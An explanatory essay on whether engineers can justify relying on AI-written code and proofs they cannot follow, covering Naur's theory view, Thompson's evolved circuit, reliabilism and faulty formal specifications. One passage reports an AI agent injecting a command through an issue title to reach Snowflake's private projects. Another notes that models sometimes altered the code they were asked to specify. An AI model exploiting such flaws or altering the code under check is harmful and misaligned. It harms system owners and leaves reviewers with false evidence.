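# Understanding and trusting AI-written code and algorithms that engineers cannot fully follow

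## What it means to be unable to follow a machine-written solution

AI systems write a large share of new software, and they also produce algorithms, circuit designs and mathematical proofs. The people who must approve, run or repair this work often cannot follow it. An engineer may see a program pass every test and still not know why it works. Few drivers have read the code that controls their brakes, but they can assume that someone at the manufacturer understood it. With machine-written code there may be no such person, which raises the question of what could justify relying on it.

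A solution here means any program, algorithm, design or machine-readable proof that an AI system produced for use. A solution is opaque if the people responsible for it cannot follow how it works with the time and knowledge they have. The same program can therefore be opaque to a team with a few days to review it but clear to a specialist who has a month.

### One small program

Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that puts a list of numbers in ascending order, and gets this:

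```
for i from 1 to n
    for j from 1 to n
        if a[i] < a[j] then swap a[i] and a[j]
```

Here a is the list, n is its length and a[i] is the number in position i. The procedure, which the computer scientist Stanley Fung published in 2021, sorts every list correctly. For example, it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. But it looks wrong, because the comparison seems to push large numbers towards the front.

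Judging whether a program is correct requires a specification, which is a separate statement of what the program must do. A specification for sorting requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain exactly the numbers in the input, each as many times as it appears there. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would count as correct. The difference between what people wanted and what they wrote down is called the intent gap.

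A test runs the program once on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. Passing on 3, 1, 2 shows that the program is correct for that input.

A formal proof covers all lists at once, in a language so exact that another program, the proof checker, can accept or reject every step. For Fung's program, the proof relies on the fact that when the outer loop has finished with position i, the first i numbers are in ascending order and the largest number in the whole list is at position i. The first pass brings the largest number to the front. Each later pass inserts one more number in its place among those already in order, so after the last pass the whole list is in order. Swapping never loses or duplicates a number, so the program also meets the second part of the specification. Formal verification uses such machine-checked proofs to show that a program meets its specification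 on every input the specification covers. A proof can also show that two programs are equivalent, meaning that they give the same output on every permitted input. For example, one could prove that this program is equivalent to a programming language's built-in sorting routine.

Even a perfect proof relies on other components, together called the trusted base. The core of the proof checker (its kernel) must be sound, the compiler must translate the code faithfully into machine instructions, the runtime and hardware must work, and the specification must be the right one.

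### Four causes of opacity

The plainest cause is size: the team could understand any single page of the solution, but there are too many pages to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that the typical engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, merged eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Human reading has not sped up to match. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, making use of the different times at which the firms adopted AI tools. It found that code review became the bottleneck with AI agents, with reviews taking longer and drawing more comments. A larger share of changes also needed revision, so some of the delay came from the quality of the code rather than the amount.

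Fung's program is opaque for a different reason. A beginner can read each of its three lines without grasping the idea behind them. A programmer who knows the textbook methods expects the inner loop to start just after position i, sees that it doesn't, and concludes that somebody made a mistake. One good sentence about where the largest number goes can remove this strangeness entirely, while more reading time does little.

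A solution's form can also prevent engineers from following it. The company might have received a neural network trained on millions of sorted lists. The network would consist of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to "compare these two numbers", so even a patient engineer could not read it in the ordinary sense. An evolved circuit from 1996, described below, is a small and extreme example.

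The last cause is that the reasons for the code are missing. Suppose the three lines turn up in a payroll system, although the language has a built-in sort that is much faster on long lists. Perhaps the lists never exceed ten entries, the built-in routine caused trouble on some old machine, or there was no reason at all. A reader can't tell which from the code. Merino, Ghafari and Nierstrasz (2026), in *Towards Actionable Visualization*, contrast AI-generated code with old, neglected human code, which someone once understood before years of undocumented changes obscured it. They argue that AI-generated code "was never legible to begin with". This is overstated, and they grant elsewhere that such code is often readable. Their stronger point is that no author ensures this readability, so it can vary from one fragment to the next without warning.

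### Naur's theory view

Engineers who cannot follow a program lack what the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur called a theory of it. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is this theory, held in the programmers' minds, and that the program text is secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, a person has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can relate each part of the text to the part of the world it deals with, explain why each part is as it is, and modify the program to meet new demands in a way that suits the existing design.

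His main evidence is the history of a compiler. Group A had written it for one programming language, and group B wanted a compiler for a modest extension of that language on a different computer. Group B was highly motivated and had the annotated program text, written design discussions and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documents. Members of group A spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible but "made entirely ineffective by amorphous additions".

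Naur argues that the documents did not suffice because a good modification depends on seeing how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and people cannot reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than they can for faces or tunes. He concludes that rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible", but a few lines later he calls the attempt at best costly and says it may produce a theory that differs from the original. The milder claim is more believable, because Naur had only two cases (the other concerned a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories), and they show that documents fell short in those cases but not that they always must.

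Naur called a program dead once the team holding its theory has dissolved. Code from an AI agent can be in that condition from the start, because no one on the team has ever held its theory. Whether this happens depends largely on how people worked with the agent. Merino and colleagues separate AI-assisted coding, where a developer reads, edits and integrates each suggestion, from "vibe coding", where the developer states an intention and accepts the output with little line-by-line review. AI-assisted coding gives the developer a fair chance of holding the theory, while vibe coding leaves the team with comprehension debt, a growing gap between the code it runs and the code its members understand.

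Two 2026 papers disagree about whether the theory can exist outside a human head. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* applies Naur's view directly and holds that the model has no way to learn the theory, so building and maintaining it remains entirely the programmer's job. *Knowledge as Code* argues that because coding agents retain nothing between sessions, the theory has to be kept outside them, chiefly in the code, where people can at least inspect it and run it. That seems right as advice on where to put information for an agent, but it is weaker as an answer to Naur, because group B had the code and much else besides and still went wrong. An agent can get through far more text than group B could, but only experiments could settle whether that compensates.

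### Relying on a program and changing it

Naur observed that a dead program may keep running and producing useful results. People discover that it is dead when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. So someone who only relies on a solution has different needs from someone who must change it.

A payroll clerk who needs a sorted list can rely on strong evidence that Fung's sorting program meets its specification, without knowing how it works. That evidence is not enough for an engineer who wants to speed the program up. Many of its comparisons look redundant, and textbook sorting programs often start the inner loop just after position i, but that edit would make Fung's program sort in descending order. The engineer can safely remove the comparisons from position i onwards instead, which is obvious to anyone who knows that each pass inserts one number among those before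 it. A test would reveal the bad edit, but the existing proof would not, because it covers only the original program.

An engineer can also trust the sorter because its proof has been checked, without understanding how it works, or understand it perfectly and still distrust the compiler. Problems start when people mistake trust for understanding, or the reverse. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that programmers who changed unfamiliar code by hand had to understand it first. A reviewer looking at an AI-generated change that has already passed the automated checks doesn't have to, and can approve it while sincerely but wrongly believing they understand it. Spinellis draws on the "illusion of explanatory depth", the finding that people overrate how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers. Applying that finding to code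 is an analogy, though not a far-fetched one.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) provides more direct evidence about trust. It analyses 527 accounts, collected in 2025, in which researchers described one task they had given to an AI tool and how they judged the result. Just over half of the accounts mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was associated with their confidence in the tool and in themselves, but had no reliable association with the checks they reported. The accounts are recollections, and the analysts counted only checks that respondents mentioned, so the true rates may be higher. Still, this does not look like calibrated trust, meaning reliance that rises and falls with how reliable the solution is. The danger is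 over-reliance, which means accepting wrong solutions or advice.

### The evolved circuit of 1996

Engineers had solutions they could not fully follow long before language models. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1997), a paper for a 1996 conference, described a circuit that nobody had designed. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells a computer can rewire by writing bits into its memory. He confined the circuit to a corner of 10 by 10 cells. It had to output 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and 0 volts for the other. The task is trivial with a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components off the chip. The circuit had to distinguish periods roughly a hundred thousand times longer than the few nanoseconds each cell takes to respond.

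Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. It began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each a complete wiring plan for the corner. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone and scored the string by the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The best string passed into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 were offspring of parents chosen with a bias towards high scores. Some offspring combined bits from two parents, and they had an average of 2.7 random mutations each. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the output switched cleanly between the two voltages. Thompson worked on another project meanwhile, and noted that the experiment "consumed no human time".

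It also left no human with an explanation of how the result worked. On the wiring diagram, only about half of the cells had any path to the output. Thompson then tested the cells with a program that froze them at constant values and kept each freeze that did no harm. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of them had no connecting path to the output. Freezing one such cell severely degraded the circuit, although its output fed no other cell. Thompson suspected that these cells had an influence through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours.

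Human engineers avoid such puzzles by splitting a system into parts that they can understand separately, restricting how the parts interact, and repeating this at higher levels. The genetic algorithm scored behaviour alone, so nothing steered it towards separable parts. It also did not confine the cells to their intended role as logic gates. The cells are physical components with continuously varying voltages, and a diagram of their logic omits the physics that made the circuit work. Later probing explained much of the circuit but did not identify the effect behind its timing.

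The physics also made the circuit fragile. It worked over the 10 °C range that occurred during the experiment, but its output began to falter when a 60-watt bulb beside the chip raised the temperature to 43 °C. When Thompson moved the best configuration to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it took another 100 generations of evolution to recover perfect performance. The circuit's correct operation depended on the laboratory's temperature and on one particular patch of silicon, which an engineer could not have discovered by reading the 1,800 bits.

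### How much code AI writes

Thompson's circuit was a curiosity, but machine-written code is now routine. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, which engineers still approve, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web. The share across the industry remains unmeasured. Both companies sell the models in question, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* cautions that such fractions depend on what is counted, such as whether throwaway scripts are included, and are a poor measure of automation.

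JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. On average, they reported that agents wrote about 47% of their code outright, and that they wrote 38% with some AI assistance and 27% entirely by hand. These figures add up to more than 100% because respondents chose ranges and the analysts averaged the midpoints. One in five developers used AI for all of their code.

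## Deciding how much of the solution must be understood

A team that gets half its code from AI agents cannot study all of it with equal care, and some of it does not need close study. Five questions help the team decide, before anyone reads the code, how much of it someone must understand.

Engineers deciding how much of a solution they must understand can start with how bad a failure would be and whether anyone could undo it. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, the programmer Mark Seemann (2026) separates errors that people can put right, such as a wrong discount or a duplicate message, from errors such as a fatal dose of radiation. In *Coding is NOT solved*, the engineer Alex Ewerlöf (2026) adds that small failures do large damage when many people use the software or when other systems depend on it closely. They do less damage when engineers have isolated the program from other systems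 and can detect failures quickly. Quick detection matters because an error that would take a minute to fix on the first day may be impossible to undo if nobody notices it for a year.

How much of a program engineers must understand also depends on whether its output is easier to check than to produce. Suppose a program splits a large number into two factors. Anyone can multiply the factors and compare the product with the original, so a user who does this every time does not need to trust the program. A delivery van's route is harder to check. A quick check can confirm that the route visits every address, but not that it is the shortest.

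The remaining questions are how long the solution will be used and who will have to change it. Naur's second group of programmers had a working compiler but could not extend it sensibly. A script written for a single day's use won't cause that problem, but if its owner starts running it every month, they should ask the questions again.

How much an engineer must understand can differ between two files in the same project. Goldsmith (2026), in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*, would let work go unread if it is reversible or if an automatic check can block it, but wants a person to read every change to the files that run those checks. His example comes from the data company Snowflake. In June 2026, a change co-authored by GitHub's AI tool Copilot Autofix left a public repository with a workflow that ran text from issue titles as commands. Five days later, an AI agent from the security firm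 Wiz exploited this by writing a command into an issue title, and gained read access to Snowflake's engineering and security projects. Wiz could not tell whether the AI tool had introduced the flaw or had missed an existing one.

### Three cases

An office manager might ask for a script that renames 3,000 photographs by date, and run it on a copy of the folder. A data centre might adopt a rule for assigning jobs to machines, like the one Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found. A manufacturer might need software to control an aircraft's flaps or the dose from a radiotherapy machine.

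| | Throwaway script | Data-centre scheduling rule | Flight or medical controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad is a failure? | Some misnamed photographs | Wasted capacity and late jobs on many machines | Deaths |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, from the original folder | Mostly: operators can restore the old rule, but the lost hours stay lost | No |
| Is the output cheap to check? | Yes, by looking through the folder | Partly: wasted capacity is easy to measure, but the best possible placement is hard to find | Rarely in time: a monitor can block extreme commands, but a moderate one can still be wrong |
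| How long will it live? | An afternoon | Years, while machines and jobs change | Decades |
| Who must change it? | Nobody | The infrastructure team | Engineers who may never meet the original team |
| What must people understand? | The task, but not the code | The idea behind the rule and the conditions it assumes | Every part, well enough to justify it to an outside assessor |

Understanding the controller's code is not enough to make it safe. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s even though a person had written its code. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) lists other problems: inadequate testing, cryptic error messages, poorly trained operators and no independent safety mechanism to catch a software fault.

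Most of the dispute is about the many cases between the photograph script, which few people would insist on reading, and a flight controller, which few would fly with if nobody had read its code.

### Martin's unread code

On 23 July 2026 Robert C. Martin, known to programmers as Uncle Bob, said on X that he did not read any of the code his AI agents wrote, because that was the only way to benefit from their productivity. His book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to write code for human readers. The post had more than 4.8 million views, according to *开发者是否应阅读AI生成代码？* (2026) on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). Martin places the agents under what he calls "extreme constraints". These include several kinds of tests, quality measures, and mutation testing, which plants small errors in the code to check whether the tests detect them.

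According to Goldsmith, Martin still "barely" looked at the code in August, but he told people to read an agent's audit of its own work very carefully, especially the part about what the agent had not done. Seemann notes that Martin has since backed away from using the harness, the tooling that steers and constrains the agents.

Martin defends the practice by comparing agents with compilers. In a post quoted in Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026), he sees no more need to check an agent's output than to check a compiler's machine instructions. Nearly every programmer trusts compilers without inspecting their output, so such trust can be sensible. But a compiler translates a program whose meaning the language definition has already fixed, and it has so many users that its bugs tend to be found. An agent starts from a request in ordinary language. Bouchery, who works much as Martin does,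 compares the agent in *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code* (2026) to a subcontractor who fills every gap in the specification by guessing. Each program is also new, so any record of success is the agent's rather than the program's, and the next version of the model may not match it. Hatherley's *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) cites evidence that updating a machine-learning system disrupts users' sense of when to rely on it, and that the joint performance of users and system drops until they relearn.

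People also rely on doctors without following their reasoning. But a patient can at least question the doctor or get a second opinion, and somebody in the profession understands the treatment. The engineer Cindy Sridharan, quoted by Huxiu, makes a similar demand of software suppliers. She says that people who don't know how their code works cannot debug it, and that no customer who cares about reliability could trust them.

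Seemann's first reaction to Martin's post was to ask how anyone could know that unread code was correct, and his second was that reading had never guaranteed it. Programmers misjudge their own code, and careful reviews miss some bugs, though they are among the better ways of finding them. He concludes that an AI-driven process only has to beat the human one, and he sees no inherent barrier to that, though he does not claim it has happened yet. The standard is fair, but it does not imply that a team should stop reading code. Seemann himself says that the most common mistake in test-driven work is leaving out a test, and a reader has some chance of noticing the omission. The useful comparison is therefore between tests alone and tests plus reading, and Seemann gives no figures for it.

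He also points out that some defects will remain even if there are fewer of them, and that courts will look for a person to hold responsible. His earlier *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026) describes the case of James Robert Liang, an engineer who went to prison for his part in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Voss also describes a 2025 California statute that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) takes a middle position. He argues that nobody has to read every line, but that every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to release it. This establishes who is responsible for a failure, but that person still needs grounds for deciding to release the code.

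### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers had already met this problem in computer simulations. Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. No human can examine every step of a large simulation, so more effort would not remove the opacity. If justification required such an examination, nobody would be justified in believing a weather forecast produced by a large simulation.

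*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) proposes a theory called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a person is justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to give true results. Durán and Formanek adapt the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. A drinker who gets a good cup from a reliable machine can expect another without knowing how the machine works, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck.

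Somebody needs grounds for calling a program reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four. Scientists can check the program against its mathematical model and against measurements, see whether differently built models agree, look at the past successes and failures of the methods involved, and ask experts.

Machine-written code can meet some of these grounds. A team can test a new program right away and compare it with a second program that has a different design. But the program has no history of its own, although it may use techniques that do, and experts can vouch for little in a design they do not understand. Durán and Formanek also require each ground to be reliable itself, and admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. This becomes a practical problem when the same AI model wrote both the program and its tests.

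Reliability also depends on which cases one counts. Hatherley points out that a comparison between doctors and a diagnostic system can give different results depending on whether it covers the whole population, one community or patients with one disease. Similarly, a payroll program could be right for 99% of employees and wrong for everyone who works abroad.

### Rare but serious errors

In 2004 Humphreys wrote that "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency" in computational science. He later objected that counting successes is not enough to judge reliability, but he did not want to go back to inspecting every step. If a face-recognition program with an excellent record places one innocent person at a crime scene, that single error may be a reason to stop calling the program reliable, even though it hardly changes the success rate.

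*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) accepts the challenge and illustrates it with the Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its flight in 1996. The rocket's horizontal velocity had exceeded what its guidance software could store in a 16-bit integer. Engineers had reused this software module from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking it against the new rocket's flight path.

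Durán replies that the users' response should depend on whether the error recurs. If a second run under the same conditions does not repeat it, they may attribute it to bad luck and keep their opinion of the program. If it does recur, one of their grounds for trust was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and they should limit or withdraw that trust. Nobody can rerun a rocket launch, and Durán concedes that Ariane 5 was a case of faulty grounds for trust.

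This works well for an investigation after the event. Before a launch, however, somebody has to know that the module is reliable only up to a certain velocity, which is hard without some understanding of the code. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises the related difficulty that judging an artefact's reliability may require examining its internal features.

### Proofs that nobody reads

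A machine-checked proof covers every input in the specification, but De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, denied that such proofs would do for software what proofs do for mathematics. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, look for mistakes, simplify it and use it in their own work. "Only a tiny fraction" of theorems come to be understood and believed by any sizable group, they wrote (quoted in Koenig, 2014, *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*). They thought hardly anyone would read proofs about programs, because these are long and dull. They also objected that real specifications are complex and that programs keep changing, with small edits often having large effects. Their 1977 conference version went further and called verification "bound to fail in its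 primary purpose".

Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accept that proving and programming are social activities but deny that formal verification conflicts with this. Finding faulty steps is one part of the social work, and a proof checker does it more reliably than tired readers. A proof checker cannot detect an intent gap, so the objection still applies there. A team that leaves a checked proof unread should have several people read the specification.

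The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a different worry in 1979, about the four-colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 by reducing all possible maps to a long list of cases, which they checked with the help of a computer. Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it, and that nobody had surveyed this one. Belief in the theorem therefore rested partly on something like an experiment, the computer's successful run.

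One reply is that mathematicians often believe proofs they have not surveyed. Lipton, one of the three critics of verification, says in *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) that he tends to think Appel and Haken were right, though not from first-hand knowledge. He knows Appel's son, who helped with the programming. That is a social process, but not a stringent one. A machine-checked version of the proof, completed in 2005, gives much better grounds for belief.

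People gained better grounds for believing the four-color theorem without gaining an explanation of why it is true. In 1998, Robin Thomas described a new and simpler proof in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, but still wrote that the result was "not yet fully understood". Tymoczko's argument shows that people can have good reason to believe a result without learning why it is true, not that they were wrong to believe this one.

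### What understanding adds

The edits to Fung's sorting program showed why someone who has to change a solution needs more than evidence that it works. Turnbull (2026), in *Why write code in 2026*, lets AI write most of his code but still writes some by hand, because where he struggles to add something without breaking the code, an agent will struggle too. When he only approves changes, he feels less ownership and misses poor code.

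Understanding a solution also lets engineers predict how it will behave outside the tested range. The Ariane module relied on a signed 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The module's good record on Ariane 4 did not reveal the problem, but an engineer who knew about this limit could have compared it with the new rocket's planned velocity and foreseen the failure without a test flight.

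Engineers who understand an idea can use it elsewhere. A payroll team that knows how Fung's program builds up its sorted list can add a new employee with a single insertion. If the team had only the proof that the program sorts correctly, it would have to sort the whole list again.

Finally, understanding a program helps people notice that it has solved the wrong problem. Durán describes an image classifier that was meant to tell huskies from wolves but relied on snow in the background, so it could label a husky in snow a wolf. If snow also tends to appear with wolves in the test pictures, such a program scores well, and people can find the flaw only by examining what the program responds to.

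Sometimes the missing knowledge is about the subject being studied rather than the program. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. Durán objects that what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, which the network did not represent. A complete account of the network's calculations would have shown which facial measurements it used, but not that faces are the wrong evidence for identifying criminals.

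## Stating what a correct solution would do

Tests, proofs and equivalence checks all compare a solution with a statement of what it should do. If that statement doesn't match what people wanted, a problem called an intent gap, the wrong solution can pass them all. These checks also give no assurance about parts that the specification leaves out, such as the parser in lean-zip, a compression library with machine-checked proofs.

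Short requests in ordinary language can easily create an intent gap. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of asking for a program that removes duplicates from a list of integers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one person would expect 1, 2, 3, 4, while another would expect 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. A language model typically writes a program that returns 1, 2, 3, 4 without asking which result is wanted. Writing a formal specification forces somebody to choose between the two readings, though they can still choose wrongly.

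Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, points out that a person who relies on a machine-checked proof needs to understand only the statement, its definitions and its assumptions. These are usually far shorter than the proof. Miranda's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a proof hundreds of pages long. The Riemann hypothesis also has a short statement, and its machine-written proof from November 2026 is far longer. Miranda's claim that a wrong statement with a valid proof is "worse than no proof at all" is too strong, since a faulty specification usually still rules out some errors.

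### A faulty specification of sorting

Suppose the company that wanted a sorting program writes this specification:

```
for all positions i < j:  output[i] <= output[j]
```

A program that always returns an empty list meets a specification that only requires the output to be in order, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. A proof checker will rightly accept a very short proof of this. Fung's program meets the same specification, so the company cannot tell from a successful proof whether it has a sorting program or a useless one.

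The company might first add that the output must be as long as the input. A program that returns the right number of zeros still passes. If every number in the output must also occur in the input, a program can turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. Requiring every input number to occur in the output as well rules that out, but 1, 1, 2 can still become 1, 2, 2. The repair that works is to count copies:

```
for every value v:  count(v, output) = count(v, input)
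```

Together with the ordering condition, this allows exactly one output for any list of numbers, because the counts and the ordering together determine which numbers appear and where. The length requirement is now redundant. If the list holds employee records to be sorted by salary, though, two people on the same salary can still come out in either order, and only the payroll office can say whether that matters.

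Experts overlook this kind of omission too. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a language for verified programs. The function it specified returns the elements that two arrays have in common. The specification required every element of the result to be in both arrays and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed the specification, so that an element is in the result exactly when it is in both arrays. Across the evaluation, automated checks found three specifications that the experts had mislabelled.

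### Ways to write a specification

Examples are the kind of specification that takes the least effort, and people can judge them without learning a formal language. The most useful examples distinguish between plausible readings of the request. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, has a language model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the developer which outputs are right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it asks whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the developer says no, TiCoder discards every candidate that keeps duplicates. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly evaluated AI-generated code 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, and approved examples don't specify what the code should do on other inputs.

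A property covers every input but does not have to determine the output. "The output is in ascending order" and "sorting a sorted list changes nothing" are both properties. Each property is easy to write, but it is also easy to leave one out, as the company did.

A contract divides the specification into a precondition, which defines the permitted inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the acceptable outputs for each input. Either part can be too strict or too loose. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all four errors with a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or return −1 if the number is absent.

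| Error | Faulty contract | Case that exposes it | Effect on a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Each number must be larger than the one before | The valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Covers too few inputs |
| Precondition too loose | Only the length of the list matters | The unsorted list 3, 2, 3 | A correct program may fail |
| Postcondition too strict | The answer must be a position in the list | Searching the valid list for 24, which should give −1 | A correct program fails |
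| Postcondition too loose | Any position holding the number will do | Answering 3 for the number 20, which first occurs at position 1 | A wrong program can succeed |

A precondition that is too strict or a postcondition that is too loose is more dangerous than a failed proof. When a proof fails, engineers at least look again, but with these errors the proof succeeds and the team gets no warning that the specification is wrong.

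A specification can also be a slow program that is obviously correct. For sorting, it could generate every ordering of the list and return the first one in ascending order. Ten numbers have 3,628,800 orderings, so this is impractical, but most people can easily see that it works. A fast program is then correct if it always returns the same output as the slow one. The drawback is that the slow program returns only one answer even when several are acceptable. If it sorts employees by pay and lists one of two equally paid employees first, an equivalence check would reject a good program that lists the other first.

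Researchers have long disagreed about whether specifications should be executable. People can test an executable specification by running it, while a declarative one, which describes correct outputs without computing them, can express more and does not depend on any algorithm. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) pair a declarative postcondition with an executable one in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and prove that the two agree on all valid inputs. They can then run any number of test cases without a separate proof for each.

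### Ways to check a specification

A team can check a specification before anyone has written a solution, starting with inputs and outputs already known to be right or wrong. The specification should accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones. Researchers call these properties soundness and completeness, but Lahiri uses the two terms the opposite way from Agarwal and colleagues. Both checks matter. When Agarwal and colleagues checked only that specifications accepted valid inputs and correct outputs, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex passed on 77% of problems. Its score fell to 58% when the specifications also had to reject invalid inputs and incorrect outputs.

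Teams can test a specification by deliberately creating wrong cases that it should reject. One method plants small faults in a correct program and counts how many of the faulty versions violate the specification. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) shows that this count alone is a poor guide to repairing the specification. In its example, a model wrote a contract for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. The postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so "a" could become "Q", and the precondition excluded valid characters such as "+". The contract caught 36% of the faulty versions, compared with 9% for an empty contract and 94% for an exact one. Removing the bad precondition fixed one of the two defects but raised the score only to 39%. Misu and colleagues instead alter the outputs, for example by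 adding 1 to a number, and score the precondition and postcondition separately, so that a low score shows which of the two is at fault.

Some specifications hold trivially. If no input can satisfy the precondition, every program meets the specification, because it never has to produce anything. The same is true if every output satisfies the postcondition. A verifier can look for both defects by trying to prove that the precondition is always false or the postcondition always true. Houdini, an older tool that does not use a language model, often produces the first defect. It starts with many candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier refutes, but the verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. Houdini had the highest acceptance rate of all the methods that Misu and colleagues compared, but in 90.7% of its accepted specifications that had a postcondition,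 the precondition rejected every valid input.

Tests of outputs alone can miss this defect. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a contract for a program that must return any integer greater than its input. They gave it a correct postcondition but a precondition that was always false. The contract scored 100% for accepting right outputs and 100% for rejecting wrong ones, yet it permitted none of the inputs the program was supposed to handle. They built the example deliberately, so it doesn't show how often models make this error.

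Finally, a second person who has not seen the request can read the formal text and write in plain words what it requires. For the company's first attempt, they would write "the output is in ascending order", and the requester could notice that this doesn't mention the input. It helps to remove descriptive names first, since a reader who sees a condition called "is_sorted_copy" may describe the name instead of the formula. Misu and colleagues took a similar precaution with language models, renaming every class and method so that the models had to work from the code.

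Little direct evidence exists on how many errors such restatements catch, but the *AUXSPEC* results suggest that the second reader should be independent. An expert review of 300 problems found errors in 21. In 9 of those, the declarative and executable postconditions contained the same misunderstanding, so a valid proof that they agreed did not reveal it.

### How well AI systems write specifications

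Agarwal and colleagues gave AI agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked them to write contracts for Verus, a verifier for the Rust language. Each agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. A contract had to pass every hidden test, including "hacks", inputs that competitors had devised to break one another's programs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of problems, two other leading models on 51.1% and 57.8%, and three open models on 21.5% to 25.5%. Newer models have replaced all three leading models, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

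The failures did not come mainly from an inability to solve the problems. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and had also attempted ordinary code. It had solved 153 of them in Python.

A specification can pass a verifier and still be poor. Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 Java specifications that a verifier had accepted, most of them written by six language models and the rest by two older tools. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in 5.6% the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe. Only 35.6% both held on at least three-quarters of the valid test runs and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong outputs.

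In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Rust. They generated 13,716 contracts with code and proofs for 762 tasks, and examined 7,081 that Verus had accepted. Only 42.3% passed checks for triviality, behaviour on test cases and equivalence to a reference contract. This understates the number of good contracts, because a contract also failed if Verus could not find a proof of equivalence, and for 55% of the contracts with a warning, the missing proof was the only evidence against them. Only 104 of the 7,081 contracts were trivial, a much smaller share than in the Java study.

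Lean's type checker is an even weaker test, since it confirms only that a formula is well formed. Nair and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol in four configurations on 189 Lean tasks, and between 85% and 96% of attempts type-checked, but they could not say how many of the specifications were right. Of the 469 that did not pass the behavioural tests, 357 had run into errors in the testing software.

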